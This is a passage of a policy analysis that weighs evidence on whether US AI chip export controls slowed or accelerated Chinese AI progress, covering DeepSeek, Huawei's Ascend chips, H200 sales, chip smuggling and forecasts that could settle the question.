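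Government support is harder to classify. China's official AI strategy of 2017 already called for world-leading results by 2025. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, argues that American chip controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, because the controls only began to take shape after 2019. Support that China would have given anyway is a confounder, so we should not credit the controls with its results. But if Beijing spent more because of the controls, the extra spending is one of their effects. Analysts would need to separate this extra spending from the rest of the budget, and nobody has published a convincing way to do so.

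The Chinese company Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, but it illegally obtained many of the parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, in 2023 and 2024. By comparison, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Huawei's early success was therefore due partly to poor enforcement of the export controls, not to the strength of Chinese manufacturing. It also does little to explain R1, because DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on Nvidia's chips.

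### Estimates of China without the controls

The most detailed attempt, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), concerns manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019, but the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale. Only one company makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The article argues that if the sale had gone ahead, SMIC would have bought many more, the Chinese government would have invested heavily, and Western rivals would have cut back in response. By its account, SMIC would then probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

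The first step is very likely, because SMIC was about to receive the machine. The later steps are judgements about companies and governments. If three of them each had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole story would have about a 51% chance (0.8³). Even if one of them failed, China could still have done much better than it did. The estimate is also about machines that the United States began to restrict years before the 2022 chip ban, so it doesn't show whether the ban worked.

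AI Frontiers concludes that the chip controls have not seriously slowed China's progress on AI models. It bases this on benchmarks that show Chinese and American models to be fairly evenly matched, but it does not estimate how good Chinese models would have been with more chips.

CSIS thinks it "entirely possible" that China would be ahead in AI by now without the controls. Before they were introduced, China was producing more AI patents than the United States and nearly as many highly cited papers, and was spending nearly as much on data centres. CSIS adds that Nvidia could not meet demand, so each chip it sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers, most of them American. That is a good reason to think the controls helped the United States relative to China, but CSIS doesn't say how likely it is that China would be ahead.

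The AI Futures Project offers a number. It tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. A company with a fixed budget could then buy 1 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5% as much. To make up the difference, the controls would have to make it 1.6 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. At RAND's figure for the usual pace of progress, a halving of the computing power needed every eight months, that is worth

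8 × log₂ 1.6 ≈ 5.4 months.

On this estimate, the controls sped a company up only if they brought its efficiency gains forward by more than about five and a half months. With Liang's figure of two to four times the computing power, the threshold would be eight to 16 months. Both calculations assume that the company's budget would have been the same without controls.

Even a gain of that size might not help China catch up, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and American companies can apply them to far more chips.

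RAND says that under tighter controls DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the H800 ban. From the chip's specifications, RAND estimates that it performs 6.7 times worse than the H100. If V3's training had slowed by that factor, it would have taken about 18.7 million GPU hours, or $37 million at the same hourly price. A company with over a billion dollars' worth of servers could probably have afforded that once. Hundreds of experiments at nearly seven times the cost would have been harder to afford, though DeepSeek could have run some of them on its old A100s.

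*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers responded to the controls. It counted how often they forked projects related to language models, meaning they copied a project in order to change it. Around major US policy announcements, forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week and forks of American projects by 0.012. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

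This is some evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers worked on. But the difference-in-differences comparison assumes that Chinese and American developers would have followed parallel trends without the controls. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first ban, and Chinese developers may have reacted to it differently from American ones. Jin and colleagues call their finding an association. Another limitation is that forks measure interest in a project, and Chinese developers could have become more interested in open models without getting better at using scarce chips.

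### What happened to Chinese chips by late 2026

Chinese chipmakers now dominate their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to lead in AI servers. By the end of September, Huawei was claiming that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

But market share can mislead. If Nvidia sells 900,000 chips in China and Huawei sells 100,000, Huawei has 10% of the market. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei has all of it without making any more chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. The Hudson Institute, which supports the controls, testified that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that a new Ascend chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

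Huawei nevertheless plans to move faster than McGuire expected. McGuire forecast that it would have nothing better than Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, until the Ascend 960 arrived at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei moved the release date for the training version of that chip forward by nine months. Huawei has yet to deliver the chip, so this counts against McGuire's forecast only if the company meets the new date and the chip performs as promised.

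### Three changes of sales policy

U.S. policy has also changed since R1. In 2025 the United States effectively banned sales of the H20 to China, then later allowed them again. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

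China received far fewer than the three million chips in McGuire's calculation. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts sales in Nvidia's third quarter at $2.4 billion, after which the company stopped shipping. Even at an unrealistically low $10,000 a chip, that would be 240,000 chips, or 8% of three million. McGuire forecast what would happen if exports were large, so this result can't prove the forecast right or wrong.

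China's response to the H200 does count against another of McGuire's claims, that China's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. The H200 is a better chip, but China refused most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A researcher cited in the article thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips. China could still be holding out for something better than the H200, but that explanation is less convincing the second time.

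In November 2026 the United States tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres, even those outside China, now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers.

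### What the Senate learned about smuggling

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he had never acknowledged this before. Huang blamed a supply chain with many layers (Cirrone, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

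Huang had good reason to avoid the admission, which makes it more believable, but it doesn't show how many chips got through. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers were also using advanced American chips over the internet, from data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained, possibly at data centres abroad, on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that China is not allowed to buy.

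Brookings had named both the black market and remote access as weaknesses in January 2025, and RAND had also named smuggling, so the evidence favours neither over the other. It does count against the view that Chinese developers no longer need American chips, because they would be unlikely to pay smugglers for chips they could do without.

### Which claims look stronger now

The critics were right that the original controls had serious flaws, since the government has repeatedly changed the rules to fix them. They were also right that the controls would not stop China from building advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, in a comparison that includes models from December 2025. Even Anthropic, which wants to keep the controls, says Chinese companies' models are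 not far behind in intelligence.

There is evidence against the claim that chips hardly matter. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users after R1 became popular, and CSIS thinks this was probably because it was short of computing power. Epoch AI reports that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the ban on advanced chips as the company's main problem well before R1 made the subject so political.

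There is weaker evidence that the controls made China's AI better overall. Jin and colleagues found signs of a change in direction, but nobody has shown that the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss of chips.

The claim that export controls helped China's chip industry as a side effect is more plausible than it was in 2025, given Huawei's faster schedule and China's reluctance to buy H200s. But Beijing wanted its own industry before 2022, and the ban on chipmaking machines has held that industry back. A critic who opposes only the ban on chips can accept both points. If Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China all along, Huawei would have found it harder to win customers.

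Supporters of the controls also made a forecast. In May 2025, RAND wrote in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that the controls might "eventually bite harder" as developers needed larger clusters of chips. CSIS likewise expected the greatest effects to come later. The reasoning is sound, but the gap between the leading American and Chinese models has not clearly widened. That does not refute the forecast, because neither organization gave a date.

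Some supporters of looser export controls made a weaker argument. After the H200 decision, Brookings published a case for loosening them that relied mainly on the view that AI progress had plateaued. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so that premise no longer holds.

### Were the efficiency gains coming anyway?

RAND describes V3 as roughly equal to GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to about a sixth in 21 months. V3 would therefore be evidence of unusual progress only if DeepSeek used much less than a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and OpenAI has not published how much it used.

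One model could also be ahead of the trend by luck or talent. Better evidence would come from several sources:

| Evidence | If the controls caused the gains | If the gains were coming anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress after October 2022 | Chinese developers speed up more than American ones | Both continue at about the old pace |
| DeepSeek's methods on chips with fast links | They save much less than on H800s | They save about as much |
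| Dated research notes from American laboratories | Few had found the same methods | Many had found them already |
| High-Flyer's plans from before October 2022 | They assume a growing supply of better chips | They already include work on the same methods |

The first comparison would be the most direct, but the difference may be hard to see. If the controls shortened the halving time from eight months to six, Chinese developers' efficiency would grow 16-fold in two years instead of eightfold. To detect this, researchers would need estimates of the computing power each developer used that were accurate to well within a factor of two. Chinese companies have reason to hide this information, especially if they use smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its data cover only 10–20% of China's computing performance.

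DeepSeek published its methods, so anyone with enough H100s could run the second test now. A method that helps only when the links between chips are slow mostly makes up for the speed lost to the controls, whereas one that helps just as much on an H100 would have been worth finding in any country. The test can't show who would have found it or when, which is why the research notes matter. CSIS reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods privately, while others were new.

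The rule of November 2026 gives both sides a chance to make a forecast before the result is known. After Chinese companies lose access to data centres abroad, the gap between Chinese and American models should shrink if scarcity speeds China up, and grow if computing power matters more. But the gap has already varied between four and 14 months, so a change of two or three months would prove little. Nvidia also stopped selling H200s in the same week, and Huawei's new chip may arrive within months, which would make it harder to attribute a change to the rule. Both sides could also forecast how much computing power Chinese developers will have in 2027. Comparing those forecasts with the actual amount would at least show whether the rule had made chips scarcer.
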